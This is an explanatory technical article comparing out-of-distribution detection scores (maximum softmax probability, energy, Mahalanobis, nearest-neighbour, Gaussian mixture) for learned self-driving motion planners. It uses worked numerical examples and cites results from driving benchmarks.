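# Out-of-distribution detection for learned driving planners: softmax, energy, Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores compared

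## What is a learned driving planner, and when is a scene unfamiliar to it?

A motion planner is the part of a self-driving car's software that computes the car's path, called a trajectory, over the next few seconds. Older planners follow rules that engineers wrote. A learned planner is a neural network, trained mostly on recordings of human driving, that takes a description of the traffic around the car and outputs a trajectory as a series of points. It outputs a trajectory for any description it receives. If the recordings covered only ordinary roads and the car enters a crowded pedestrian zone, the planner still returns several seconds of positions in the usual format, with nothing to mark them as a guess.

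Out-of-distribution detection is meant to catch such cases. A second program, usually far smaller than the planner, scores how closely each scene resembles the training data. When the score is low, the system can hand control to a human or save the recording for later training. Researchers developed most of these methods on image classifiers. Wang, Zhou and colleagues wrote in *REDOUBT*, a paper at the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, that nobody had yet used these methods in motion planning, and they tested the main ones on four planners.

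### One scene through a planner

Two of those four planners come from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced PlanTF, and *PLUTO* (Cheng, Chen and Chen, 2024) introduced the planner of the same name. Both learned from nuPlan, a public collection of about 1,300 hours of driving from four cities. Suppose the car is on a street with two lanes in its direction, behind a slow van, with the left lane free and some traffic cones at the kerb.

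The planner receives no camera images. Other software has already turned the sensor data into a list of objects, and PLUTO works from four kinds of input:

- the car's own state at this instant: position, heading, velocity, acceleration and steering angle;
- the van and every other moving road user, with two seconds of history written as changes from one time step to the next, plus the size of each;
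- static objects such as the cones, with their position, heading and size;
- the map, as chains of points along the lanes, each point carrying its distance from the lane's left and right edges.

A small network for each kind of input converts every object and every stretch of lane into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. A Transformer (the type of network that also underlies language models) then passes the vectors through several layers, each of which updates every vector using all the others. The van's vector then depends on the free lane beside it as well as on the van. Together, these networks form the scene encoder, and its outputs are the latent features. PLUTO's encoder produces one vector per object or lane piece, so the number of vectors changes from scene to scene. A detector that compares whole scenes needs a single vector of constant length, so its builder must pick one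 (the car's own, for example) or pool them.

Next the planner proposes several candidate trajectories. PLUTO combines each lane the car could follow with several options for how far the car travels along it, and each combination yields one eight-second trajectory and one raw number, its logit. For the van, two sensible candidates are to stay behind it or to pull left and overtake. In training, the right answer is the candidate whose stretch of road contains the point where the human driver ended up. Training raises that candidate's logit relative to the rest. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one.

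So a candidate's probability is an estimate of how likely the human would have been to choose it, not of whether it is safe. Because the probabilities must add up to one over the available candidates, the planner cannot assign any probability to "none of these".

The last step is the choice. In its standard tests PlanTF passes its trajectory on unaltered. PLUTO adds a check: it keeps the candidates with the highest scores, simulates how the car would actually follow each one, and grades the results by hand-written rules for progress, comfort, traffic law and time to collision. It then picks the candidate with the largest total

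π = π_rule + α·π₀,

where π₀ is the network's own score, π_rule the grade from the rules and α a fixed weight. The car can therefore end up driving a candidate that the network ranked third. Cheng and colleagues also tested PLUTO without this step, which matters for anyone who wants to know what the network alone can do.

### Where a detector can read

A detector can conveniently use either the candidate logits at the pipeline's output or the latent features halfway through. The maximum softmax probability and the energy score both use the logits. The first measures how strongly the network prefers one option, and the second measures how large the logits are overall. Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances use the latent features to measure how far a scene lies from the training scenes. In what follows, a higher score always means a more familiar scene, so distances carry a minus sign.

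Both kinds of reading are post-hoc. In their survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) apply this term to methods that use only a trained model's intermediate results, leave its parameters unchanged, and treat each sample independently. They say these methods are popular because they need little computation and are easy to deploy.

For a car, a further and probably stronger reason is that retraining a planner to flag odd scenes better produces a different planner, whose driving someone must then test again. Wang and colleagues froze the weights of the scene encoder and the trajectory decoder to preserve planning quality. Their detector added between 3 and 11 milliseconds per scene, while a planner running twenty times a second has 50 milliseconds for each scene.

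"No retraining" refers only to the planner. Wang and colleagues' detector is a neural network, which they trained for 2,000 passes over the planner's latent features. The simpler distance scores also need the training scenes' features, or statistics computed from them.

### Who decides what is unfamiliar

A scene is in-distribution, or familiar, if it is of a kind found in the training data, and out-of-distribution, or unfamiliar, if it is not. The two are fairly easy to separate for an image classifier, which has a fixed list of categories. If a network is trained to tell cats from dogs, for example, a photograph of a truck is out-of-distribution because it fits neither category. A planner outputs a path instead of a category, and traffic scenes differ by degrees, so the people who build a test have to decide which scenes count as unfamiliar.

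Wang and colleagues separated familiar from unfamiliar scenes by frequency. Of the 73 labelled scenario types in nuPlan, they called the more common half, which makes up 95% of the data, familiar and the rest unfamiliar. A left turn through dense traffic is familiar under this rule, while driving through a pick-up and drop-off area is unfamiliar. They trained each planner on 300,000 scenarios of only the familiar types, then tested it on 19,685 scenarios of both kinds.

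Two other research groups, whose results come below, defined unfamiliar scenes differently. One treated whole cities as new. The other took a standard simulator and added objects and situations that its usual scenarios lack. A quiet, straight street in Stuttgart is unfamiliar by city but very likely familiar by scenario type, so we can't infer from a detector's good results under one definition that it will do well under the other.

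The frequency rule is imperfect because automatic tools assigned nuPlan's labels, and a scene with a rare label isn't necessarily strange. Scenes that share a common label may also vary little. In *Learning to Drive by Imitating Surrounding Vehicles*, Sonmez, Krasowski and Arcak (2025) added up how much each vehicle observed in nuPlan changed its heading, and found that most barely turned. These vehicles kept their lane and sped up or slowed down slightly, so much of the driving a planner is familiar with is uneventful.

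A planner can also crash in a type of scene it trained on. Lu and colleagues distinguish out-of-distribution detection from detecting errors on familiar inputs.

### Planning, predicting, and the two ways to test a plan

A planner decides where its own car will go, while a trajectory predictor forecasts where *other* road users will go. PLUTO does both, since its rule check requires a forecast of the van's path, but the two tasks call for different tests. Comparing a forecast with what really happened is a fair way to grade it, because a bad forecast doesn't change the traffic. A bad plan, however, moves the car, and the next plan has to start from there.

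An open-loop test ignores this, because it only measures how close the planner's plan for a recorded scene comes to what the human driver did. In a closed-loop test, the simulated car follows its plans, which affect the situations it faces next. A nuPlan simulation lasts 15 seconds, at ten steps a second. In non-reactive simulations, other road users replay their recorded movements whatever the car does, while in reactive ones, other vehicles follow a simple formula for keeping their distance.

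Open-loop and closed-loop scores can differ widely. Cheng and colleagues trained versions of the PlanTF network on different descriptions of the car's own state. A version that received the car's past movements scored 90 out of 100 in open loop and 57 in non-reactive closed loop, while a version that received only the present position and heading scored 81 and 86. They attribute this to the first version having learned to continue the car's past motion, which resembles human driving in open loop but fails once the car has to respond to anything. PLUTO's input leaves out the car's own history for this reason.

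In closed loop, a planner's small errors add up and can carry the car into positions that no human driver in the recordings reached, even on a street that was familiar at the start. *Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding random errors to the acceleration and steering commands. On Val14, nuPlan's usual set of validation scenes, PlanTF's non-reactive score fell from 84.27 to 51.97 under the strongest independent jitter, and to 42.69 when the errors tended to persist from one moment to the next, as a crosswind would. CaRL, a planner trained by trial and error in simulation (reinforcement learning), lost less than seven points in either case. Its training had already taken it through many bad positions. An open-loop test of a detector includes none of these drifted states.

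### What new scenes do to the driving

Detecting new scenes is worthwhile only if planners don't cope well with them, and the other half of *Shift & Drift* suggests that they don't. The team, from Mercedes-Benz and two German universities, converted drone recordings of real traffic into nuPlan's format. This produced 1,182 scenarios in Sindelfingen, Stuttgart, Munich, Berlin and San Francisco, with many more pedestrians and cyclists than nuPlan usually has. No planner was trained on the new cities, whereas Val14 comes from the same regions as the training data.

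| Closed-loop score (0–100) | Val14, non-reactive | New cities, non-reactive | Val14, reactive | New cities, reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF | 84.27 | 34.00 | 76.95 | 49.44 |
| PLUTO | 92.88 | 36.74 | 92.06 | 63.03 |
| PDM-Closed (hand-written rules) | 92.84 | 48.07 | 92.12 | 49.95 |
| CaRL (reinforcement learning) | 93.87 | 72.57 | 93.12 | 70.27 |
| Replay of the human driver | 96.39 | 90.71 | 82.02 | 71.63 |

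The scores of PlanTF and PLUTO fall very far, even with relaxed limits. Canevaro and colleagues had found that nuPlan's default limits gave low scores to reasonable human driving in these streets (the human replay scored only about 65), so they relaxed several of them. For example, they cut the minimum time to collision from one second to half a second.

Much of the loss in score comes from the planners making too little progress. In the non-reactive runs, PlanTF and PLUTO each covered at least a fifth of the human driver's distance in only about 52% of the new scenes, though they avoided at-fault collisions in 86% and 89% respectively. Sindelfingen also pulls the average down heavily, because it supplies 490 of the scenarios and PLUTO scored 11.94 there, against 45 to 62 in the other cities.

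Unfamiliarity may not explain all of the drop in scores. PDM-Closed has no training data for a scene to be far from, yet its score still fell by 45 points. The new cities are also harder, at least for planners designed with nuPlan in mind. The table shows that a planner's score in the setting it was designed for is a poor guide to its score elsewhere, but it does not separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of difficulty.

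A second benchmark comes closer to doing so. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) contains 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Each pair matches a familiar route with a novel one that has the same location and traffic but differs in one respect, such as animals crossing the road instead of pedestrians, or a construction site without its warning sign. Across seven learned driving models, the success rate on the novel routes was on average 22.8% lower, relative to each model's rate on the familiar routes. The novel routes were solvable, since a rule-based program succeeded on 95.3% of them, compared with 97.0% of the familiar ones. That program had full access to the simulator's data, and the team had extended it to handle the new situations.

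Perception errors cannot explain all of these drops, because one of the seven models, PlanT 2.0, receives the true positions of objects, much as PlanTF and PLUTO do. It had the largest relative drop, from 85.0% to 58.0%. The other six drive from cameras, and one of them also uses laser scanning. Gerstenecker and colleagues traced one of PlanT's failures to traffic cones. When they removed the cones from a construction site but left the big warning sign, its combined score fell from 100 to 0. A single mailbox on the centre line triggered a full evasive manoeuvre, though there was nothing to go around. The network had apparently learned to go around small objects in a certain arrangement, without learning to recognise blocked lanes in general. Andreas Geiger, a co-author, said that strong benchmark results "may just be strong memorization", Futurism reported.

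For the four strongest models, situations that called for unpractised behaviour, such as waiting at a completely blocked road, cut the combined score by 53.6% on average. Unfamiliar-looking reasons to slow down or stop cut it by only 7.2%. All of these results come from a simulator. The authors call its realism limited and do not claim that the figures carry over to real roads.

### Two numbers for judging a detector

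A detector outputs a score, and someone must set a threshold to turn that score into a decision about whether a scene is unfamiliar. Two standard measures evaluate detectors before anyone chooses a final threshold.

FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar scenes that pass a detector when its threshold is set to let 95% of familiar scenes pass. With 20 familiar scenes and 5 unfamiliar ones, the threshold lets 19 of the familiar scenes pass. If 3 of the 5 unfamiliar scenes also pass, the FPR95 is 60%. Lower is better, and a detector that scores at random gets about 95%. The name is short for "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate", where "positive" means familiar, so a false positive is an unfamiliar scene that passes. The threshold fixes the rate of false alarms, which are familiar scenes that don't pass, at one in 20.

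AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly picked familiar scene scores higher than a randomly picked unfamiliar one. The 20 familiar and 5 unfamiliar scenes form 20 × 5 = 100 such pairs. Suppose the two rejected unfamiliar scenes score below every familiar scene, which puts 40 pairs in the right order. Suppose the three accepted unfamiliar scenes score above 2, 5 and 8 of the familiar scenes. They score below the other 18, 15 and 12, which adds 45 correct pairs. The AUROC is then 85%, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect.

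The AUROC can change while the FPR95 stays the same. If the same three scenes instead score above 12, 15 and 18 of the familiar ones, they still pass the unchanged threshold, so the FPR95 is still 60%. But only 55 of the 100 pairs are now in the right order, so the AUROC is barely better than chance. A detector may also rank most scenes well and still have a poor FPR95, because a few familiar scenes with very low scores pull the threshold so low that nearly everything passes.

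## How do scores based on the planner's trajectory probabilities work?

The detectors that need the least computation use only the numbers the planner has already assigned to its candidate trajectories. The four common scores of this kind are maximum softmax probability (MSP), maximum logit, entropy and energy. They require no stored training scenes or second network, only a short calculation per scene.

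### Candidates in place of classes

All four scores were written for image classifiers, which turn one logit per class into probabilities just as a planner does with its candidates. Even the training can match. The planner in *Validity Learning on Failures* (2024) generates a set of candidates for each scene, and a small scoring network gives each one a logit. The candidate closest to the human driver's path plays the part of the correct class, and the training minimises cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers:

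loss = −log p_y

Here p_y is the probability of the correct candidate y. A formula written for classes therefore runs on candidates without any change.

The analogy between candidate trajectories and image classes is imperfect. "Cat" means the same thing in every image, but candidate 2 may be a left turn in one scene and a slow crawl in the next. An image usually has one correct label, while a scene often has several good plans, and the recording shows only the one the human driver chose.

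### The four formulas

Call the logits z₁ to z_N. Softmax gives candidate i the probability

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_j),

where the sum runs over all N candidates. The MSP is the largest of these probabilities. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed it in 2017 as a baseline for later methods to beat. It relies on an observation about classifiers, which tend to be more confident on familiar inputs than on unfamiliar ones.

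The maximum logit is the largest z_i. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) proposed it because the MSP did poorly on classifiers with hundreds of classes. When many classes look alike, the probability spreads over them, so a photograph of a dog whose breed is hard to tell gets a low MSP even though nothing about it is unfamiliar. On a network for recognising 365 kinds of place, switching from MSP to maximum logit raised the average AUROC from 76.0% to 85.8%. The gain was only 0.14 points on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten fairly distinct classes.

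Entropy measures how evenly the probability spreads over the candidates:

H = −Σ p_i log p_i

The entropy H is 0 when one candidate has all the probability and log N when all N candidates are equally probable. According to the documentation of pytorch-ood, a library of detectors, unfamiliar inputs tend to get less concentrated probabilities. High entropy should therefore indicate an unfamiliar scene, and a detector uses −H as its score. Wang and colleagues took their version from research on predicting the motion of other vehicles.

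The energy score comes from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*:

energy score = log Σ exp(z_i)

The energy score takes its name from physics, where low-energy states are the likely ones. The original formula therefore has a minus sign in front, which the score here omits. It also has a temperature parameter, which equals 1 here. The score is a smoothed maximum of the N logits. It is never below the largest logit and exceeds it by at most log N.

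Taking the logarithm of the MSP shows how the scores are related:

log MSP = largest logit − energy score

Both terms on the right tend to be high for familiar inputs, so subtracting one from the other removes much of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs that a detector needs. This is Liu and colleagues' main argument against the MSP. In their example, a CIFAR-10 classifier gave a familiar photograph an MSP of 1.0 and an unfamiliar picture of a house number 0.99, but the images' energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11.

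Over six sets of unfamiliar images, the energy score cut the average false-positive rate at the strict threshold (FPR95) from 51.04% to 33.01%. The overall ranking improved much less. Average AUROC rose from 90.90% to 91.88%, and AUROC fell on two of the six sets.

### Three candidates worked through

Suppose a planner proposes three trajectories. The table gives the four quantities, before the change of sign, for four possible sets of logits. H is the entropy.

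| Logits | MSP | Entropy | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 1 | 0.91 | 0.37 | 4 | 4.09 |
| 1, −2, −2 | 0.91 | 0.37 | 1 | 1.09 |
| 4, 4, 1 | 0.49 | 0.79 | 4 | 4.72 |
| 1, 1, −2 | 0.49 | 0.79 | 1 | 1.72 |

For the logits (4, 1, 1), the exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 2.7, which sum to 60.0. The MSP is 54.6/60.0 = 0.91, and the energy score is log 60.0 = 4.09. For (1, −2, −2), every logit is 3 lower, so the exponentials and their sum are all about 20 times smaller. The energy score falls by 3, but the MSP stays at 0.91 because softmax depends only on the gaps between the logits.

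If strange scenes typically produce low logits for every candidate trajectory, because even the best one fits poorly, then energy and maximum logit will catch a scene with logits (1, −2, −2), but MSP and entropy cannot.

The logits (4, 4, 1) could come from an ordinary junction with two good routes. Their MSP is only 0.49, so a detector that flags any MSP below 0.6 would flag these logits but not (1, −2, −2). More training would not fix this. If half the human drivers at such junctions turned left and half went straight on, the planner would minimise cross-entropy by giving each route a probability of 0.5. Even a perfectly trained planner therefore has a low MSP and a high entropy wherever the driver has a free choice. Wang and colleagues call this one-to-many relation between scenes and plans a main obstacle to using detectors from image classification.

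The energy score is higher for the junction than for (4, 1, 1), because a second candidate with an equal logit adds at most log 2 = 0.69, so the junction isn't flagged as unfamiliar. This could matter for PLUTO, which proposes more candidates where the car has more lanes to follow. If the same logits repeat for three lanes instead of one, the scene is no more or less familiar, but the energy score rises by log 3 = 1.10 and the MSP falls to a third of its value. Only the maximum logit stays the same.

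Probability can also be split between candidates that are nearly the same path. If the two 4s in (4, 4, 1) belong to trajectories half a metre apart, the plan is in effect settled, with a combined probability of 0.98 for the pair. *Centaur* (2025), a method that adapts a driving model while it is in use, sorts the candidates into five groups by expected outcome and computes the entropy over the groups, so that near-duplicates don't inflate the uncertainty. This doesn't help at the junction, where turning left and going straight on belong in different groups.

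Anyone reproducing the energy score for planners should check whether its inputs are logits or probabilities. Wang and colleagues define p_i as a candidate's probability, then write the energy term that they combine with a density model as log Σ exp(p_i). Taken literally, that formula again gives (4, 1, 1) and (1, −2, −2) the same score, 1.52, and with three candidates its value always lies between 1.43 and 1.55. They probably meant logits, because they write that they avoid using softmax probabilities directly, and their baselines for MSP and maximum logit gave different results, which could not happen if both took the maximum of the same probabilities.

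### Does training fix the level of the logits?

The case for energy depends on unfamiliar scenes having lower logits. Liu and colleagues argue that training brings this about. They write the cross-entropy loss as

loss = −z_y + log Σ exp(z_j)

Each training step raises the correct logit z_y and lowers the others. Since the correct logit usually dominates the sum in the energy score, training raises the score of familiar inputs overall. This is the basis for the claim that the score is aligned with how probable the input is.

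But the loss doesn't determine the overall level of the logits. Adding a constant c to every logit lowers the first term by c and raises the second by c, so the loss stays the same. For a given scene, the logits (4, 1, 1), (1, −2, −2) and (104, 101, 101) therefore all give the same loss. The constant can also differ from scene to scene without changing the loss.

The individual training steps show the same thing. Each step raises the correct logit in proportion to 1 − p_y and lowers each other logit in proportion to its probability. For (4, 1, 1), with the first candidate correct, these amounts are 0.09 up and 0.045 down for each of the other two, which sum to zero. If the logits could move freely, their average would never change. Starting from (0, 0, 0), they might reach (2, −1, −1), and the energy score would rise from 1.10 to 2.09. Training therefore tends to raise the score, as Liu and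 colleagues say, but the whole rise in this case comes from wider gaps between the logits, which also affect the softmax score. The loss does not create the difference in level between (4, 1, 1) and (1, −2, −2).

Burapacheep and Li (2024) state the objection more generally in *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector*. A classifier learns how probable each class is *given* the input, not how common the input is, so its usual scores can't strictly be read as likelihoods. They then show how the energy score can be given such a reading. They force every feature vector to have length one and assume that each class's features cluster around their own direction, following a von Mises-Fisher distribution. If the classes are also equally common, the log-sum-exp of the logits equals the log density of the features, up to a scale factor and a constant. This requires training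 the network in a special way, so it can't be used for a planner that is already trained and tested.

### Why energy often works anyway

Networks can't move their logits freely, because they compute them from shared features with shared weights. In an ordinary classifier, each class has its own set of weights in the last layer, and the loss changes these sets by amounts that sum to zero across classes, as it does with the logits. Most training also includes weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at every step. Together, the two drive the sum of the class weights towards zero, so the average logit ends up about the same for every input. Energy then measures how far the best logit is above the average, whereas the MSP depends mostly on how far it is above its closest rivals. This gives energy an advantage when several classes look alike.

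It is doubtful whether this carries over to planners. Wang and colleagues used weight decay, for instance at 0.0001 for PlanTF and PLUTO. But a scoring network like the one in *Validity Learning on Failures* applies the same weights to every candidate, so there are no separate sets of weights to cancel out, and weight decay does not force the average logit to be equal across scenes. That average can vary with the scene, and whether it falls in unfamiliar scenes has to be measured for each planner.

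*ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) examined the second-to-last layer of an image classifier. On familiar images, the average activation was nearly the same for every unit in the layer. Unfamiliar images produced very high activations in a few units, which fed into the logits and made the classifier look confident. *ReAct* therefore caps every activation at the 90th percentile of activations on familiar images. On ImageNet, a collection with a thousand classes, this cut the FPR95 of the energy score from 58.41% to 31.43%, but that of the MSP only from 66.95% to 58.28%. The logits evidently held a good deal of information about familiarity that the high activations had obscured. The cap changes no weights, so one could try it on a planner.

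*TriScore* (2026) corrects a different distortion. Some classes have higher logits than others on familiar data, whatever the image shows, and this biases the energy score. *TriScore* therefore subtracts each class's average logit before computing the score. This suits a planner less well, because the same position in its list of candidate trajectories may hold different manoeuvres in different scenes.

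Training can make the level of the logits meaningful. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned their classifier on a large set of unrelated images, with a penalty whenever a familiar image had too low an energy score or an unrelated one too high. The average FPR95 fell from 33.01% to 3.32%. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that, in the ideal case, such training makes the energy score a linear function of the probability that an input is familiar, so it does the same job as a classifier trained to tell the two sets apart. For a planner, this would mean collecting unfamiliar scenes in advance and changing the network's weights, both of which a post-hoc score is supposed to avoid.

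Without that training, whether energy beats the MSP depends on how unfamiliar the inputs are. In Burapacheep and Li's comparison on ImageNet, energy had a lower average FPR95 than the MSP on three sets of clearly different images (38.39% against 51.45%), but a higher FPR95 on NINCO, a set that is deliberately close to the familiar classes (60.58% against 56.87%). Unfamiliar traffic scenes still consist of lanes, cars and kerbs, so I expect results on them to be more like those on NINCO.

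### Planners without usable logits

Some planners rate each candidate separately, so the candidates don't compete for probability. *PlanWAM* (2026) describes one that predicts whether each candidate would pass each of six simulator tests, which include avoiding collisions, staying on the drivable surface and making progress. *iPad* (2025) describes another that predicts a single combined grade for each candidate. Both use binary cross-entropy, the loss for yes-or-no questions, so adding a constant to the logits changes the loss. On one of PlanWAM's tests, a logit of 4 means a predicted 98% chance of passing, a logit of 1 means 73%, and a logit of −2 means 12%. The objection about the level of the logits therefore doesn't apply to these planners, but the level represents the expected quality of the plan, not the familiarity of the scene.

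For such planners, the maximum logit is a more natural choice than the MSP. Hendrycks and colleagues faced the same situation with images that have several labels, where each label has its own yes-or-no logit. Applying a softmax to those logits to get an MSP lowered the AUROC by 19.6% on MS-COCO, a standard collection of such images.

A planner that regresses a single trajectory outputs only coordinates. With one candidate, the MSP would be 1 and the entropy 0 in every scene. One substitute is to produce several trajectories, usually by training several networks, and measure how much they disagree. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) built a planner on this principle in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*. It detected some kinds of unfamiliar scene and could request help from a human driver when its uncertainty was too high.

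Diffusion planners refine random noise step by step into a trajectory. Each run produces a different trajectory, without a logit. *Decision-Making with Lightweight Confidence-Aware Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore ranks its diffusion planner's proposals with a separate scorer, which weighs the quality of each trajectory against a language model's confidence in the manoeuvre behind it. A maximum softmax probability (MSP) computed from the language model's probabilities would reflect that model's training data, not the diffusion planner's.

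One can also draw many samples, group them as in *Centaur*, and treat each group's share of the samples as its probability. This gives an MSP and an entropy but requires many runs per scene. It can't give an energy score, because that score depends on the overall level of the values, and shares always add up to one.

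## How do scores based on distance between scenes work?

Distance scores don't use logits, so they also suit planners that regress a single trajectory or generate trajectories by diffusion. To fit a detector, developers run each training scene through the frozen planner once, collect the latent features, and either store them or reduce them to a few statistics. On the road, the planner already computes the current scene's features, and the detector measures how far they are from the training features.

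A Mahalanobis detector stores the average of the training vectors and their spread around it. A nearest-neighbour (kNN) detector stores the vectors themselves. A latent Gaussian mixture (lGMM) stores several averages, each with its own spread.

### Distance in standard deviations

Latent features vary much more in some directions than in others, so a deviation that is common in one direction can be rare in another. The Mahalanobis distance accounts for this by measuring deviations in standard deviations. Suppose there are two uncorrelated features with mean (0, 0) and standard deviations 2 and 0.5. A scene at (3, 0) then has a Mahalanobis distance of 3/2 = 1.5, and a scene at (0, 1.5) has a distance of 1.5/0.5 = 3. The second scene is half as far from the mean as the first in Euclidean distance, but twice as far in Mahalanobis distance.

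For longer vectors with correlated numbers, the squared distance is

d²(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μ),

where z is the scene's feature vector, μ the mean and S the covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how each pair varies together. The inverse of S has the same effect as turning the axes until the numbers are uncorrelated and then dividing each by its standard deviation. The score is −d².

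Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, designed the detector for image classifiers. They computed a mean μ_c for each class c, and a single S for all classes from every training image's deviation from its own class mean. The class with the nearest mean determines the score:

score(z) = max over c of −(z − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

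They justify this by a link to softmax. If each class's features follow a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution and all classes share S, the class probabilities have exactly the form of a softmax classifier. Multiplying out the squared distance shows what the softmax leaves out:

d² = zᵀS⁻¹z − 2μ_cᵀS⁻¹z + μ_cᵀS⁻¹μ_c

The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax, as a constant added to every logit does. The distance score keeps this term, which grows fastest as the features move far from all the classes.

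The distance formula accounts for only part of the published accuracy. On a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, with pictures of house numbers as the unfamiliar images, Lee and colleagues' results correspond to an FPR95 of 67.5% for the MSP and 45.5% for the distance alone. Two additions lowered the FPR95 to 3.6%. One shifts each input slightly in the direction that raises its score, which requires an extra backward pass through the network. The other combines distances from several layers, with weights fitted on validation samples. Applying the formula to a planner without these additions will probably give less accurate detection than the best published results.

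### One Gaussian where there are no classes

The simplest way to apply the method to a planner is to compute one mean and one covariance matrix over all the training scenes, but this changes what S measures. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that Lee and colleagues' shared matrix differs from the covariance of the whole dataset because it leaves out the differences between the class means. With a single Gaussian, S also reflects the differences between situations such as waiting at a red light and merging at speed.

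Suppose the training scenes form two clusters, centred at (−3, 0) and (3, 0), each with a variance of 0.25 in each direction. The overall mean is (0, 0) and the overall variance along the first axis is 9 + 0.25 = 9.25, so a scene in the middle of either cluster is at a distance of 3/√9.25 = 0.99. A new scene at (0, 0) has distance 0 and therefore the highest possible score, although it is unlike anything in the training data.

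nuPlan's scenario types could serve as the missing classes, but nothing in a planner's training would pull the features of all left turns together. Training a classifier does pull the features of each class towards their mean, and *MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) uses this effect to explain why distances to class means work. The link to softmax doesn't carry over either, since a planner's softmax compares candidate trajectories within one scene.

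Even a classifier's features may not be Gaussian. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) tested the features of each class for normality and rejected the Gaussian assumption at the 5% level. With thousands of images per class, such a test also rejects normality when the deviations are too slight to matter, so this result alone isn't enough reason to rule out the method.

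### Distance to the nearest training scenes

Sun and colleagues' alternative makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. The detector stores the training vectors, sorts them by their ordinary distance from the new vector z, and takes the k-th:

r_k(z) = ‖z − z_(k)‖

Here z_(k) is the k-th closest stored vector, and the score is −r_k. In the two-cluster example, the new scene at (0, 0) is about 3 from its nearest neighbours, while a scene inside a cluster has neighbours close by. The detector therefore flags the new scene, which the single Gaussian missed.

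The distance also gives an estimate of density. If k of the n stored vectors lie within radius r_k of z, the density around z is roughly k/(n·V), where V is the volume of a ball with that radius. This estimate falls as r_k grows, so ranking scenes by −r_k puts them in the same order as ranking them by estimated density. Sun and colleagues proved that thresholding r_k matches the best possible decision rule based on the estimated density, assuming unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly over the regions where familiar ones are rare. Unfamiliar traffic scenes probably aren't spread that evenly, since they share most of their contents with familiar ones.

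In practice, nearest-neighbour methods first divide every feature vector by its length, so that only its direction counts. (The example above needs raw features, because (0, 0) has no direction.) On ImageNet, this division lowered the FPR95 by 61 percentage points. Familiar images had longer vectors than unfamiliar ones, and long vectors can lie far apart even when they point in similar directions. Without the division, familiar images could therefore have the larger neighbour distances. A planner's familiar scenes may not have longer vectors, so this has to be checked. If the encoder ends in a layer normalisation, as many Transformers do, the vectors may already have similar lengths.

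The best k varied widely between datasets. Sun and colleagues used 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 (similar images in a hundred classes) and 1,000 for ImageNet. If k is too large, rare scenes look unfamiliar even when the training set includes them. Suppose it contains 150 roundabouts and k is 200. The 200th neighbour of an ordinary roundabout is some other kind of scene, perhaps a long way off. If k is too small, a few stray vectors can make a strange scene look familiar. This second problem is worse in driving data, because scenes recorded moments apart are nearly identical and a single odd event can leave a dozen near-copies in the store.

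The stored scenes can also be used to set the cut-off. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes computing the k-th neighbour distance of every reference vector, sorting the distances, and placing the threshold so that a chosen share lies above it. Each stored vector is its own nearest neighbour at distance zero, so the search should skip the vector being scored. Computing the distances for familiar scenes held back from the store avoids this problem.

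On the same CIFAR-10 classifier, kNN had a lower average FPR95 than Mahalanobis (29.15% against 37.94%), but which method did better depended on the test set. Mahalanobis did far better on house numbers (9.24% against 27.97%) and far worse on photographs of places (83.50% against 47.84%).

### What the detectors cost

For Wang and colleagues' 300,000 training scenarios, with 128 numbers of four bytes in each feature vector, the memory and arithmetic come to:

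| Detector | Numbers stored | Memory | Multiplications per scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Gaussian | 16,512 | 66 kB | about 16,500 |
| Mixture of six Gaussians | 99,078 | 0.4 MB | about 99,000 |
| kNN, all scenes | 38.4 million | 154 MB | 38.4 million |
| kNN, 1% of scenes | 384,000 | 1.5 MB | 384,000 |

At twenty scenes a second, an exhaustive kNN search reads about 3 GB of memory per second. A modern processor can do this, but the search competes with the car's other software. In Sun and colleagues' ImageNet tests, which searched about a million vectors of 2,048 numbers each, kNN took 10.31 milliseconds per image, including running the classifier, compared with 7.04 for the MSP. The planner's store would hold less than a fiftieth as many numbers. Their Mahalanobis detector took 35.83 milliseconds, but it compared each image with a thousand class means, while a planner's single Gaussian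 has only one mean.

Most of the stored vectors may be unnecessary. On ImageNet, keeping a random 1% of them and reducing k from 1,000 to 10 to match gave an FPR95 of 54.32%, compared with 54.68% for the full set. But ImageNet's classes are about equal in size, while nuPlan's scenario types differ greatly in frequency. A random 1% sample would keep only one or two of the 150 roundabouts, so sampling each scenario type separately would be safer.

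### Several Gaussians

The latent Gaussian mixture is a compromise between one Gaussian and a full store. It describes the training features by a handful of Gaussians with different centres, spreads and weights:

q(z) = Σ φ_c N(z | μ_c, S_c)

N is the Gaussian density, and the weights φ_c add up to one. The score is log q(z). The usual fitting procedure, expectation-maximisation, starts from a rough grouping of the scenes. It computes the probability that each scene belongs to each Gaussian, re-estimates the Gaussians from the scenes weighted by those probabilities, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

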